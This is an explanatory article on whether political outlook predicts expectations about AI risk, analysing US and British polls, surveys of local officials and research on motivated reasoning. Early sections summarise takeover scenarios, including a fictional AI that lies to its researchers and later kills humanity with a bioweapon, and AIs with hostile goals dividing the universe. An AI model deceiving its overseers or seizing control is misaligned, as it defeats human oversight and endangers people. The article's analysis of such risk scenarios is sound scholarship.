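# Political outlook and the reliability of expert judgement on AI risk scenarios

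## What is the claim that politics predicts views on AI scenarios?

Researchers, company heads and ordinary citizens disagree about where artificial intelligence (AI) is heading. Some expect machines to take control from people within years, while others expect something closer to the spread of electricity. Commentators sometimes suggest that these disagreements follow political ones, so that one could guess what a person expects of AI by knowing whether they are a libertarian, a conservative or a social democrat. This matters most for experts, because nobody can yet check their long-range forecasts against the outcome, and it would be hard to tell if a forecast merely reflected the forecaster's politics. Testing the claim requires care because "views on AI", "politics" and "predicts" can each mean several things.

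### The futures in dispute

Most of the argument concerns competing-intelligence scenarios, in which AI systems compete with humans, or with one another, for control or resources. The best-known kind is a sudden AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control and humans cannot take it back. *AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story by the AI Futures Project, has one ending of this kind. In that ending, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, finds signs that its most advanced system has been lying to its researchers, but carries on because China is only months behind. The US government deploys the system throughout the military and uses it to industrialise quickly. Once there are enough robots, the AI releases a bioweapon that kills everyone.

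Humans could also lose control gradually, without a coup or any plotting by AI. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) observe that economies and states serve people fairly well because they need people. Workers earn wages and spend them, so firms make what workers want. If AI does the work instead, money stops flowing mainly to workers, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits has little reason to represent its citizens. Firms that keep humans in charge lose business to firms that do not. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such accounts, notes that they all assume technical progress will continue without interruption.

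The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term singleton for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), he wrote that this agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the main features of its domain, such as taxation and territory. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a friendly superintelligent machine would all qualify. A state might become a singleton through AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises the possibility that a decisive advantage in superintelligence would turn international relations from anarchy into hierarchy. The milder ending of *AI 2027* comes close to a singleton under human control, since a small committee of company leaders and officials ends up with a superintelligence that serves the committee's aims.

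In a multipolar scenario, many AI systems or their owners hold power and none can dominate the rest. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes one. OpenBrain now has two strong rivals, each a month behind, and a Chinese competitor. Three AI systems eventually strike a bargain to leave Earth alone and split the rest of the universe. Two systems whose goals are hostile to their makers' get three quarters, and the third system and its human allies get one quarter. The three then build a fourth system to enforce the deal. That system looks much like a singleton as Bostrom defines it, so the labels "multipolar" and "singleton" can overlap.

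The view that AI will remain an ordinary technology contradicts all of these. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University argues that large economic and social effects will take decades, and that people and organisations will stay in control throughout. It compares AI to electricity, which hardly showed in the productivity statistics for nearly forty years after Edison's first central generating station. Factory owners had to redesign their buildings and working methods before they gained much from electric power.

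### Likelihood, badness and policy

"AI as Normal Technology" presents the statement "AI is normal technology" as a description of current AI, a prediction about its future and a prescription for how to treat it. Surveys and debates often mix such claims. In particular, they need to separate how likely an outcome is, how bad it would be and what people should do about it. A person's p(doom), the probability they assign to AI causing human extinction or a comparable disaster, measures only likelihood. Answers to the poll question "How worried are you about AI?" blend likelihood and badness. If a pollster asks whether government should slow AI down, the answers are opinions on policy, and the pollster can't tell which forecasts lie behind them.

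Bostrom thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form, but he treated whether it would be good, bad or neutral as a separate question. A good singleton could stop arms races, but a bad one would ruin a whole civilisation at once, with no healthy rival left to overtake it. A reader can therefore accept his forecast and dread the result. The word "multipolar" can obscure this distinction because it can describe a policy as well as a forecast. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) uses it for a recommended policy that mixes deterrence, nonproliferation and national competitiveness, in contrast to a "Monopoly" strategy in which one project holds advanced AI for itself. Someone who favours a multipolar world does not necessarily expect one.

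People can give similar odds of an AI catastrophe and still respond differently, as Geoffrey Hinton and Elon Musk did. Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, put the chance that AI systems take over at 10% to 20% in an interview reported by Fortune, though he called the figure a "wild guess". He said he was in the unfortunate position of agreeing with Musk. According to TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity*, Musk had said in March 2024 that he probably agreed with Hinton on 10% or 20%, but thought that "the probable positive scenario outweighs the negative scenario". Hinton said he wanted to speak openly about the dangers, free of his ties to a large technology company. Musk kept building AI at his own company, xAI, and said in July 2025 that he would want to be there to see it even if it turned out badly (Hetzner 2025, *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for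 humanity*).

Hinton and Musk gave the same number for somewhat different outcomes, since Hinton spoke of AI taking over and Musk of AI ending humanity. A survey that asked them only for a probability would still have recorded no disagreement. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher at the University of Louisville, puts the odds of AI wiping out humanity at 99.999999% and wants development to stop. His much higher forecast could entirely explain his disagreement with Musk over policy, but Hinton's differences with Musk must have some other source.

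It is important to separate policy views from forecasts because opinions on regulation, state power and private enterprise are a large part of political outlook, and we would expect them to affect views on AI policy. A party gap over AI regulation is therefore weak evidence that politics shapes anyone's forecast. The claim is interesting, and worrying in the case of experts, only when it is about how likely a scenario is.

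### What counts as political outlook

Researchers measure political outlook in several ways, and their choice of measure can change what they find. The simplest measure is the party a respondent identifies with or has registered for. Recalled vote is similar, but it depends on which candidates stood and leaves out people who did not vote. Many surveys ask respondents to place themselves on a scale from left to right, or in the United States from liberal to conservative. This shows how far left or right they consider themselves, but it combines economic and social opinions into a single score.

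Other scales measure those opinions separately. A libertarian-authoritarian scale uses statements about obedience, tradition, censorship and punishment to measure how much control over personal conduct a respondent will accept. Scales of cultural values measure more generally whether people prefer hierarchy or equality, and whether they think individuals should fend for themselves or the community should look after them. In American usage, "libertarian" can also mean someone who wants little government in the economy as well as in private life, and this is the relevant meaning in most arguments about AI.

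An American libertarian and a social conservative may both vote Republican and give similar answers to a left-right question, but they have reasons to disagree about AI. The libertarian may mainly fear a licensing office that decides who can build powerful systems or, worse, a single authority that controls such systems. The conservative may accept a strong state that keeps ahead of China, and may see AI as a threat to work, family and faith that calls for firm rules. Averaging their positions gives a "Republican view" that neither of them holds. Researchers who record only party cannot detect this difference, and may conclude that politics has little to do with views on AI because they did not measure the political beliefs that matter.

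### What "predicts" means in numbers

When statisticians say that one thing predicts another, they usually mean that the two are correlated. A correlation is a number between −1 and 1. If the correlation between politics and views on AI scenarios is 0, knowing a person's politics doesn't improve a straight-line estimate of their view. If it is 1 or −1, the estimate is exact. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variance, which is the proportion of the spread in people's answers that goes with the spread in their politics.

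Suppose a pollster puts a yes-or-no question about AI to 100 supporters of each of two parties.

| | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Party A | 76 | 24 |
| Party B | 54 | 46 |
| Both | 130 | 70 |

Party accounts for only about 5% of the variance in answers, despite the 22-point gap. If each yes counts as 1 and each no as 0, the average answer is 0.65, and the variance (the average squared distance from that figure) is 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275. The party averages, 0.76 and 0.54, each lie 0.11 from the overall average, so party accounts for 0.11² = 0.0121 of the variance. Dividing 0.0121 by 0.2275 gives about 0.053, and the square root of that is the correlation, about 0.23.

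The other 95% of the variance is between members of the same party. Knowing a person's party would not help anyone guess that person's answer, because "yes" is the better guess for members of both parties. That guess is wrong for 70 people out of 200. For party to account for half the variance with the same overall average, about 99% of one party and 31% of the other would have to say yes.

A 22-point gap could still decide a referendum. But the claim that Republicans and Democrats differ on AI is much weaker than the claim that you can tell what a person thinks about AI from their politics, and a poll can support the first while giving almost no support to the second. A correlation also doesn't establish a cause. Politics may shape people's views on AI, or a third trait may explain both, a possibility that people raised almost as soon as the claim appeared in writing.

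### An early version, from 2009

Phil Goetz's *Are you a Democrat singletonian, or a Republican singletonian?* (2009) is a short post on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. Goetz assumed that people choose a position on singletons for emotional reasons, as he thought they choose a political party. He rejected the usual accounts of how the two main American parties differ, writing that both want change, run up deficits and care about liberty of some kind. He preferred an idea he attributed, with some doubt, to the linguist George Lakoff: Republicans want government to be a stern father who protects them from strangers, and Democrats want it to be a forgiving mother who meets their needs. Supporters of both parties would therefore want a singleton to take care of them, though in different ways, and those who wanted none would be libertarians.

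This was speculation. Neither Goetz nor anyone who replied offered survey or experimental data. Readers voted the post down to a score of −14.

Goetz's guess is more specific than later versions of the claim tend to be. He was guessing what people would want, which concerns how bad a singleton would be and what policy to adopt, and he said nothing about whether Democrats and Republicans would give a singleton different odds. (In the comments, he did try to connect preferences to likelihood, asking whether we could tell from the emotional needs behind party choice if a singleton lies ahead.) His guess also implies that the two parties don't differ on whether to have a singleton at all. He proposed a divide between libertarians and everyone else, so a poll that compares only Democrats with Republicans, as many current polls on AI do, could neither confirm nor refute it.

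The best objection came from a commenter called dfranke, who was "pretty sure" that people willing to entertain the question at all leaned heavily libertarian. Goetz took this as support for the claim, arguing that if libertarians dominate the discussion, the issue does divide people along party lines. Dfranke answered that the correlation exists because taking either libertarianism or rule by an AI seriously requires a willingness to depart from the mainstream, and most people dismiss both as crazy. On this account, openness to unusual ideas brings the same people to both topics, and their politics need not affect what they conclude about either. Goetz's reply also confused who joins the discussion with what they think, since the number of libertarians discussing singletons doesn't show how many of them want one.

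A blogger at the economics site Econlib (2009) had made a similar observation that August, also as a remark rather than a finding. The blogger wrote that attending either of two conferences, due within a week of each other, was a signal of being "highly open". One was on seasteading (founding self-governing settlements at sea), and the other was the Singularity Summit, on the prospect of machine intelligence surpassing human intelligence.

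Other commenters criticised the psychology. Psychohistorian argued that the strict father and nurturing parent models can be made to favour almost anything after the fact, and that a clever person could use either one to argue for or against farm subsidies. jimrandomh thought parties were just teams, whose members back whatever policy they believe their team has chosen. If that is right, party could have predicted little about views on superintelligent machines in 2009, when neither party had taken a position on them. Stuart Armstrong wrote that he wanted a singleton because the alternatives seemed worse, which is an argument about outcomes and doesn't rely on either model of parenting.

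LessWrong had surveyed its readers a few months earlier. The write-up, *Survey Results*, counted 62 libertarians among the 138 people who gave a usable answer on politics, or 45%, along with 53 liberals, 17 socialists and 6 conservatives. Dfranke was therefore roughly right about the forum's readership, though liberals were not far behind. Of 114 respondents with an opinion on the Singularity, 85 preferred the version of Eliezer Yudkowsky, the forum's founder, and 29 preferred that of the economist Robin Hanson, his opponent in a long-running debate. *Survey Results* also lists the statistically significant correlations found among a couple of hundred pairs of answers, and none links politics to views on the Singularity. This is very weak evidence against a link, because the write-up does not make clear whether that pair was tested, and six conservatives were too few for Goetz to have learned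 from them what Republicans want.

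## How strongly does politics predict what the public and officials think?

In the United States, a person's party very weakly predicts how likely they think an AI catastrophe is. It predicts what they want the government to do about AI slightly better, although the two parties' supporters still overlap heavily. Pollsters have asked about both many times since 2023, but all their polls predate the midterm elections of November 2026, in which the data centres that run AI have become a campaign issue.

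### How likely people think a catastrophe is

Public First, a London research firm, surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico between 13 and 15 September 2026 and grouped them by their vote in the 2024 presidential election. According to Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026), 17% of Trump voters and 17% of Democratic voters thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. A further 17% of Trump voters and 26% of Democratic voters saw a significant risk, and 27% and 29% saw a moderate one. In total, 61% of Trump voters and 72% of Democratic voters saw at least a moderate risk.

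The gap is 11 points for those who saw at least a moderate risk, 9 points for those who saw at least a significant one, and zero for those who were near-certain. Democratic voters therefore don't seem to be more alarmed across the board, since we would then expect more of them in the near-certain group too. The 11-point gap is probably not due to chance, which would seldom produce a gap of more than five points with about 700 people on each side. But it is small. The 2024 vote accounts for about 1.4% of the variance in these answers, by the same calculation as for the imaginary poll in the previous section.

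The wording also allows respondents to consider how bad an outcome would be. One respondent might call a 5% chance of extinction "moderate" because so much is at stake, while another might call it "low". Some of the 11-point difference between the two groups could therefore reflect how they use the word "risk" rather than what they expect to happen.

The gap was even smaller in an earlier poll. In April 2025, Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, asked a nationally representative sample what AI would do to the economy and society. In that poll, 53% of Republicans and 60% of Democrats believed AI would threaten the future of humanity. The parties' supporters also gave similar answers about more ordinary effects. In each party, 29% expected AI to make them more productive, and 19% of Republicans and 22% of Democrats thought it would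 make people less lonely.

Fox News found similar agreement in a December 2025 poll of 1,001 registered voters. More than 40% of both Democrats and Republicans expected AI to increase income inequality over the next five years.

These party gaps look even smaller next to the effect of changing the question. When the magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026, 27% said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI (Jain, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). That September, 63% of Politico's respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Much of the difference must come from asking people what is likely in one poll and what concerns them in another, because although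 public alarm may have grown over the summer, it is hard to believe that it nearly tripled.

Many respondents have probably given the question little thought. Only 6% of the voters in The Argument's poll listed AI among their two most important issues, and a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but didn't list AI. People who make up an answer on the spot are easily swayed by wording, so a gap of seven or eleven points in a single poll is weak evidence of a settled difference between the parties.

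### What people want done

The gaps are usually wider when pollsters ask about policy or the pace of development. In the Politico poll, 44% of Trump voters wanted to pause AI development to reduce the risks and 40% wanted it to continue unabated, compared with 58% and 28% of Democratic voters. According to Politico's summary, quoted in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026), Trump voters in particular wanted to keep a lead over other countries, including China. Trump voters can therefore fear AI as much as Democratic voters do and still oppose a pause because they fear China's AI more.

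Comparing Trump and Democratic voters also leaves out the least certain people. In the whole sample, 22% did not know whether to support a pause, compared with 16% of Trump voters and 13% of Democratic voters, so the share must have been much higher among people who voted for neither side. Politics would therefore probably account for even less of the variance in the public as a whole than it does among voters.

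Eichen and colleagues found that 54% of Republicans and 66% of Democrats favoured strict government regulation of AI. They had expected a partisan divide, because the parties disagree about regulating business in general. They described the two parties as "of one mind", whereas Goddard's headline described a gap only two points wider, on pausing AI, as polarisation. "Of one mind" seems closer to the truth for regulation, since majorities of both parties support it, although support was 12 points higher among Democrats.

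A poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, found a wider partisan gap over the pace of AI development. About three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans said AI was developing too fast, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. "Too fast" means faster than the respondent would like, so the question is neither a forecast nor quite a policy question, and two people who expect the same progress can answer it differently. Some respondents may also hear it as a question about President Trump's policy, since he has argued against slowing down.

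In the same poll, about eight in ten adults, including most Democrats and most Republicans, said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. The two groups differed more over other priorities. Republicans cared more about economic growth and competition with China, while Democrats cared more about environmental harm.

The widest partisan gap on risk comes from a question about how serious the risks are. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious in an Economist/YouGov poll of 18–21 September 2026. The 24-point gap between Democrats and Republicans complicates the contrast between small gaps on risk and large gaps on policy. One explanation is that "the risks of AI" covers much more than extinction,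 and a Democrat may be thinking of discrimination, lost jobs or a data centre's demand for water. This is more likely than Democrats simply choosing the strongest available answer more readily, because equal shares of the two sides chose the strongest answer in the Politico poll.

| What respondents said | Date | Republicans or Trump voters | Democrats or Democratic voters | Gap in points | Share of variance | Reported by |
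|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Likelihood** | | | | | | |
| AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | Sept 2026 | 17% | 17% | 0 | 0% | Blaze Media |
| There is at least a moderate risk that it will | Sept 2026 | 61% | 72% | 11 | 1.4% | Blaze Media |
| AI will threaten humanity's future | April 2025 | 53% | 60% | 7 | 0.5% | Eichen and colleagues |
| **Seriousness** | | | | | | |
| The risks of AI are very serious | Sept 2026 | 29% | 53% | 24 | 6% | YouGov |
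| **Policy and pace** | | | | | | |
| Government should strictly regulate AI | April 2025 | 54% | 66% | 12 | 1.5% | Eichen and colleagues |
| AI development should pause | Sept 2026 | 44% | 58% | 14 | 2% | Blaze Media |
| AI is developing too fast | Autumn 2026 | about 50% | about 75% | about 25 | about 7% | Los Angeles Times |

The shares of variance are calculated from the published percentages, assuming the two political groups are equal in size. Even where the gap between the groups is widest, differences within them account for at least nine-tenths of the variance.

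Neither party has yet persuaded most of the public on AI. In July 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy. On crime, by comparison, 43% agreed with the Republicans and 29% with the Democrats. Only about half of people who identify with a party told AP-NORC that their own party was better equipped to handle AI. So the gaps in the table may reflect early views that could still change.

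### Did the parties change places after 2023?

In a May 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll that The Messenger reported, 70% of 2020 Trump voters expressed worries about AI, compared with 60% of Biden voters. By September 2026, Democratic voters were 11 points more likely than Trump voters to see at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. If the two polls measured the same thing, the gap shifted by 21 points.

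These two polls can't establish a reversal, though. Reuters/Ipsos reported worry, while Politico asked people to grade the risk, and wording alone can change the answers a lot. The groups also differ, because some of Trump's 2024 voters had not voted for him in 2020, and some of his 2020 voters had since left him.

It would be better to compare answers to one question that the same pollster asked twice. Fox News asked voters how worried they were about AI in 2023 and again in December 2025. The share who were extremely or very worried rose by seven points to 63%, with rises of 10 points among Democrats and 13 among liberals. Since the average rise was seven points, worry among Republicans must have grown more slowly. That fits a real shift towards Democrats being the more worried party, but each survey included only a few hundred supporters of each party, so a difference of this size could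 be due to chance.

Surveys of local officials from 2022 and 2023, described below, also provide some independent support for the starting point. Republicans were slightly more pessimistic than Democrats about how AI would affect health and quality of life. This is the same direction as the Reuters/Ipsos result, although the respondents and questions were different.

Democrats probably overtook Republicans in general worry about AI between 2023 and 2026. It is much less clear whether they also came to see extinction as more likely than Republicans do, because these polls include no repeated question about it. If the gap did reverse in three years, that would count against the view that opinions on AI follow from deep and lasting political values. Those values are unlikely to have changed so quickly, so something more short-term, such as current news, would have to explain the reversal.

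### Do party gaps survive when researchers account for other traits?

Republicans and Democrats differ in age, sex, education, religion and other traits, any of which might produce a gap in opinion between the parties. To account for this, researchers use regression to estimate how much each trait adds to a prediction when the others stay the same.

When Eichen and colleagues controlled for race, education, gender, income, age and ideology, party no longer had a significant effect on support for regulating AI. This is weaker evidence against a political effect than it sounds, because ideology is itself part of political outlook. The result means that party adds little once you know how liberal or conservative someone is, but ideology might still matter a good deal. The researchers reported this test only for regulation, so it is unclear whether the seven-point gap over the threat to humanity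 would remain after the same adjustments.

In *Study Report*, for the website Clearer Thinking, Travis M. measured overall concern about AI by averaging 403 Americans' ratings, from October 2025, of how concerned they were about 16 possible problems. The regression included three political measures (how conservative people were in general, on fiscal matters and on social ones) and nine other traits, such as age, income, religiosity and knowledge of AI. None of the political measures predicted overall concern. Women and more spiritual people were slightly more concerned, but all 12 traits together explained only 8% of the variance in concern.

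A regression that includes three overlapping measures of politics can miss a political effect, because each measure leaves little for the others to explain. Travis M. also looked at simple correlations between politics and each of the 16 concerns, which avoid that problem. Conservatives were less concerned about AI increasing inequality (r = −0.22) and about bias and discrimination (r = −0.16), correlations that account for about 5% and 3% of the variance. None of the other 14 concerns had a notable correlation with conservatism.

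In the Fox News poll, similar shares of both parties expected AI to widen the income gap. Taken with the result for inequality, this suggests that conservatives and liberals can make the same forecast but differ in how much the outcome concerns them. The comparison is tentative because the two surveys used different samples.

Travis M.'s list of 16 concerns also comes closer than most polls to the competing-intelligence scenarios. It included superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans in essentially all domains, and the gradual handover of control to AI systems, which resembles the slow loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues describe. The handover ranked seventh in *What's scaring people about AI?*, Travis M.'s shorter account of the study. Political outlook had no notable correlation with concern about either superintelligence or the handover.

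Travis M. counted a correlation as notable only if it was stronger than 0.15. The 11-point gap in the Politico poll corresponds to a correlation of about 0.12, which would have been too weak to count. The study can therefore rule out a strong link between politics and fear of AI taking control, but not one as weak as the polls suggest. Its participants came from an online recruitment platform and may not represent the country well.

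Pollsters seldom ask Americans to separate AI acting by itself from people misusing it. When Quinnipiac did so in September 2026, 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents harming humanity, and 52% about humans using AI to do harm. So respondents who say they fear that AI threatens humanity may not have a takeover in mind, and the party gaps in the table may not be gaps in belief about AI takeover specifically.

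### Local officials in the United States

If politics shapes expectations about AI, the effect should be easier to see among elected officials, who follow politics more closely than most voters and have more reason to know their party's line. In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,028 county, municipal and township officials, 524 in 2022 and 504 in 2023. They asked what AI would do between 2025 and 2050 and which policies would benefit the country. Their regressions controlled for the officials' gender, age, education and race, and for characteristics of the places they served, including how those places voted in 2020.

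Party was strongly linked to policy views but had almost no link to expectations about AI's effects. Democrats were significantly more favourable than Republicans to 13 of 15 policies. The parties differed significantly on only two of 17 possible effects of AI, physical health and quality of life, and Republicans expected worse outcomes on both. The parties did not differ significantly on surveillance, misinformation, jobs, the strength of American democracy or the chance of a war between great powers.

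The differences on policy were also larger. In the model, Republicans score about 0.7 points lower than Democrats on a five-point scale in support for government regulation of AI, but only 0.3 to 0.4 points lower in expectations for health and quality of life. The difference in support for a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone regardless of need, was 1.7 points.

Hatz and colleagues had less data on policies than on effects, because each official saw only five of the 15 policy questions and a larger share of the questions about effects. A lack of data therefore probably doesn't explain why they didn't detect more party differences over effects. A better reason for caution is that they counted "I don't know" as a neutral answer, which can make the groups look more alike on questions where many people are unsure. Treating those answers as missing produced 21 more statistically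 significant results across all traits, so they may have missed some small party differences over effects. These are unlikely to close the gap between the two kinds of question.

The largest party gaps were over policies the parties had argued about long before AI became a concern. The gap was widest on basic income, followed by corporate taxes, wage subsidies and the social safety net. The gap over rules to make AI systems safe, robust and fair was only about a third as large as the gap over basic income. There was no significant party gap on stricter data privacy, which 80% of officials supported. Officials seem to have answered many of the AI policy questions as they would have if the questions had not involved AI.

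The share of Republican officials who thought government should regulate AI also rose, from 43% in 2022 to 68% in 2023, while the share of Democratic officials rose from 75% to 84%. The gap fell from 32 points to 16. Hatz and colleagues interviewed different officials each year and could not show statistically that Republicans had moved further than Democrats, so the narrowing is uncertain. Still, it would be unwise to assume that a party gap over AI policy will last.

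These surveys did not ask about extinction or AI takeover, and local officials have little say over the most advanced systems. Federal politicians are harder to survey, but their votes give some indication of their views. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from President Trump's tax and spending bill, and Eichen and colleagues note that 17 Republican governors had opposed the ban. Such a vote doesn't show what anyone forecasts, though, and some senators may have cared more about states' rights than about AI.

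### Britain and other countries

In Britain, political outlook is linked to expectations about AI at least as much as to views on regulating it. In *How political orientation shapes attitudes to AI*, Sippy, Margetts and colleagues (2025) analysed a large survey for British Social Attitudes, a long-running series of studies of public opinion. They placed respondents on left–right and libertarian–authoritarian scales, rather than grouping them by party, and compared the third nearest each end of each scale. For each of eight uses of AI, they subtracted a respondent's level of concern from the benefit the respondent saw, which gave a score between −3 and +3.

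People on the right were more positive about seven of the eight uses, all except driverless cars. The gap was 0.8 points for deciding welfare eligibility and 0.7 for facial recognition in policing, but only 0.1 for detecting cancer risk and for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Authoritarians were much more positive than libertarians about police facial recognition (1.6 against 0.7) and more negative about driverless cars (−0.9 against −0.4). Most of these differences remained after the researchers accounted for ethnicity, digital skills, income, age and education, but most were weak. For large language models, politics and these other traits together explained about 4% of the variance in attitudes.

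The left and right also differed clearly over specific harms. Job losses from robotic care assistants worried 62% of people on the left and 44% of those on the right, while job losses from large language models worried 48% and 37%. Yet 76% of people on the left and 70% of those on the right said that laws and regulations would make them more comfortable with AI. This six-point gap over regulation is smaller than most of the gaps over harm, which is contrary to the American pattern.

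The questions may explain part of this. British respondents ticked concerns on a list, and someone might leave job losses unticked because they think them either unlikely or acceptable. A person could also say laws would make them more comfortable without wanting Parliament to pass any. None of the questions covered extinction or loss of control, so the British results don't show whether politics predicts p(doom).

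On several questions asked in Britain, opinion divided more along the libertarian-authoritarian scale than the left-right one. Sippy and colleagues suggest that libertarians may like driverless cars because the cars widen choice and competition. But these libertarians were more likely than authoritarians to welcome AI laws (77% to 67%), so they are not libertarians in the American sense.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, found no link between left-right ideology and support for AI regulation. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. They asked whether AI requires regulation, then ran a conjoint experiment, in which people chose between made-up proposals whose features varied at random, to measure how much each feature affected the choice. On average, people preferred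 safety to innovation, public authority to self-regulation by companies, and international rules to national ones, and left-right ideology did not shape those preferences either.

The main results pool all seven countries, however. "Left" and "right" mean different things in China and in the United States, and opposite patterns in two countries could cancel out. A null result for the pooled sample is therefore compatible with the modest gaps American pollsters find. Perceived risk from AI did predict support for regulation.

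The British and American results make more sense together if political gaps are larger on questions that touch more closely on older disputes. Welfare eligibility and police powers divided the British left and right before AI was involved, as taxes and basic income divided American officials. Questions about cancer scans, loneliness and data privacy produce little division, even when they concern regulation. Human extinction has so far been closer to this second group, which would explain why estimates of its likelihood differ so little between the parties. A pause in AI development has already become tied to rivalry with China, and forecasts of AI takeover could become political in the same way.

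## Why might political outlook and AI forecasts go together?

Political outlook and AI forecasts may go together because of bias, if people bend their expectations to suit their side. The link could also arise without bias, if both depend on the same beliefs about how the world works or if some third trait affects both. These explanations lead us to expect different patterns in the polls.

### Protecting one's standing in a group

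Most people gain almost nothing from an accurate view of a remote risk, because their opinion won't change what AI companies do. But they may lose something if friends and colleagues think they have switched sides. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, argued that people therefore judge evidence by whether its conclusion fits their group. This identity-protective reasoning can only start once people associate a view with a group. They then quickly accept evidence that suits their group and search the rest for faults. The people best at finding faults should be the most biased, so knowledge would widen the gap between groups instead of closing it.

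In *Cultural Cognition of the Risks and Benefits of Nanotechnology*, Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2009) tested whether people's cultural values affect how they judge an unfamiliar technology. Few Americans knew much about nanotechnology at the time. The researchers measured participants' values, then gave some of them a short, balanced account of its possible benefits and dangers and gave the others no information. Among participants who had not read the account, people who favoured hierarchy and self-reliance judged the technology much as people who favoured equality and community did. Among those who had read it, the two groups' judgements differed.

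In a later experiment, *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) asked Americans to interpret a small table of results. The task is hard because raw counts can mislead. Suppose 200 of 300 patients who used a skin cream got better, compared with 80 of 100 who did not use it. More users recovered, but the recovery rate was 67% with the cream and 80% without it, so the cream seems to do harm. Each participant saw figures like these, presented either as a trial of a skin cream or as the effect of a handgun ban on crime. People who were good with numbers did better than others on the skin cream version. On the handgun version, they did much better when the correct answer suited their politics, and this political gap was wider among them than among less numerate people.

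The finding about numerate people has not held up well. Persson, Andersson and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment in *A Preregistered Replication of Motivated Numeracy*, and Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) ran another test on a large American probability sample. Neither team found that the political gap grew with numerical ability. These results remove one reason to think that AI experts would be more biased than the public, but they don't show that experts are less biased.

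Republican and Democratic local officials barely differed over what AI would do. If identity-protective reasoning were already shaping views on AI, we would expect the parties to differ widely on how likely various outcomes are, as well as on policy, especially among people who follow politics closely. The most likely reason for the small gap is that neither party had yet adopted a view of AI that its members needed to defend.

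### Disliking the remedy

People may also doubt that a problem exists because they dislike the proposed solution. Campbell and Kay (2014) called this *solution aversion*. In one of their experiments, participants read a forecast of global warming along with a remedy based on either government regulation or the free market. Republicans were much more likely to accept the forecast when it came with the free-market remedy. The remedy made no such difference to Democrats. Campbell and Kay also found the effect on the other side of politics, where supporters of gun control played down the frequency of violent break-ins when the proposed solution was looser gun laws.

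Someone who distrusts the state may find it easier to dismiss AI takeover as far-fetched than to accept it as a risk. If AI systems might seize control from humans, it becomes harder to object to government licences, inspections or even a world authority with power over computing.

Politicians have now proposed such a remedy. On 3 September 2026, Bernie Sanders, an independent senator who votes with the Democrats, and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines the term to cover AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, and any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had written rules. People who broke the ban could spend up to 20 years in prison, and the United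 States would seek a similar ban everywhere else.

Sen. Bernie Sanders' office says in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* that the bill is meant to stop "AI oligarchs" from building machines that humans cannot control. Solution aversion predicts that opponents of big government would give AI takeover lower odds after reading about this bill than after reading about, say, a private insurance scheme. Conversely, people who already want to curb large technology companies might find the danger easier to believe because they like the remedy.

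No experiment appears to have tested whether people discount the risk of AI takeover when they dislike the proposed remedy, and some people don't fit that pattern. A contributor to *Who is advocating for regulations?*, a discussion on LessWrong, described libertarians who want government regulation, which they would normally oppose, because they fear AI could cause human extinction.

The policy writer Dean Ball is a less clear-cut case. In *Before Leviathan Wakes*, he described himself as a classical liberal who is also a conservative, and opposed almost all AI regulation. Yet he told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that there was an 80–90% chance of superintelligence within 20 years. Someone who wanted to avoid regulation at any cost would be unlikely to give such a forecast. But Ball doubts that such an AI could instantly achieve whatever goal it had, and rogue AI isn't his main worry. He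 thinks superintelligence is likely but discounts the scenario that would most justify regulating it. Solution aversion could explain this, but so could his simply finding the arguments for that scenario weak.

### Following party leaders

Most voters have no time to study AI, so they may rely on party cues, signals from leaders about which view belongs to their side. A voter hears what a trusted politician thinks, assumes the politician has good reasons or shares the voter's interests, and adopts the view. This can happen even if the voter feels no threat to their identity and has no opinion about the remedy.

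In *Party Over Policy*, Cohen (2003) showed how strong party cues can be. He gave liberal and conservative students a description of either a generous or a strict welfare programme. When he told them which party supported it, they tended to follow their own party, even if the programme went against their usual principles. Most did not think the party's position had influenced them.

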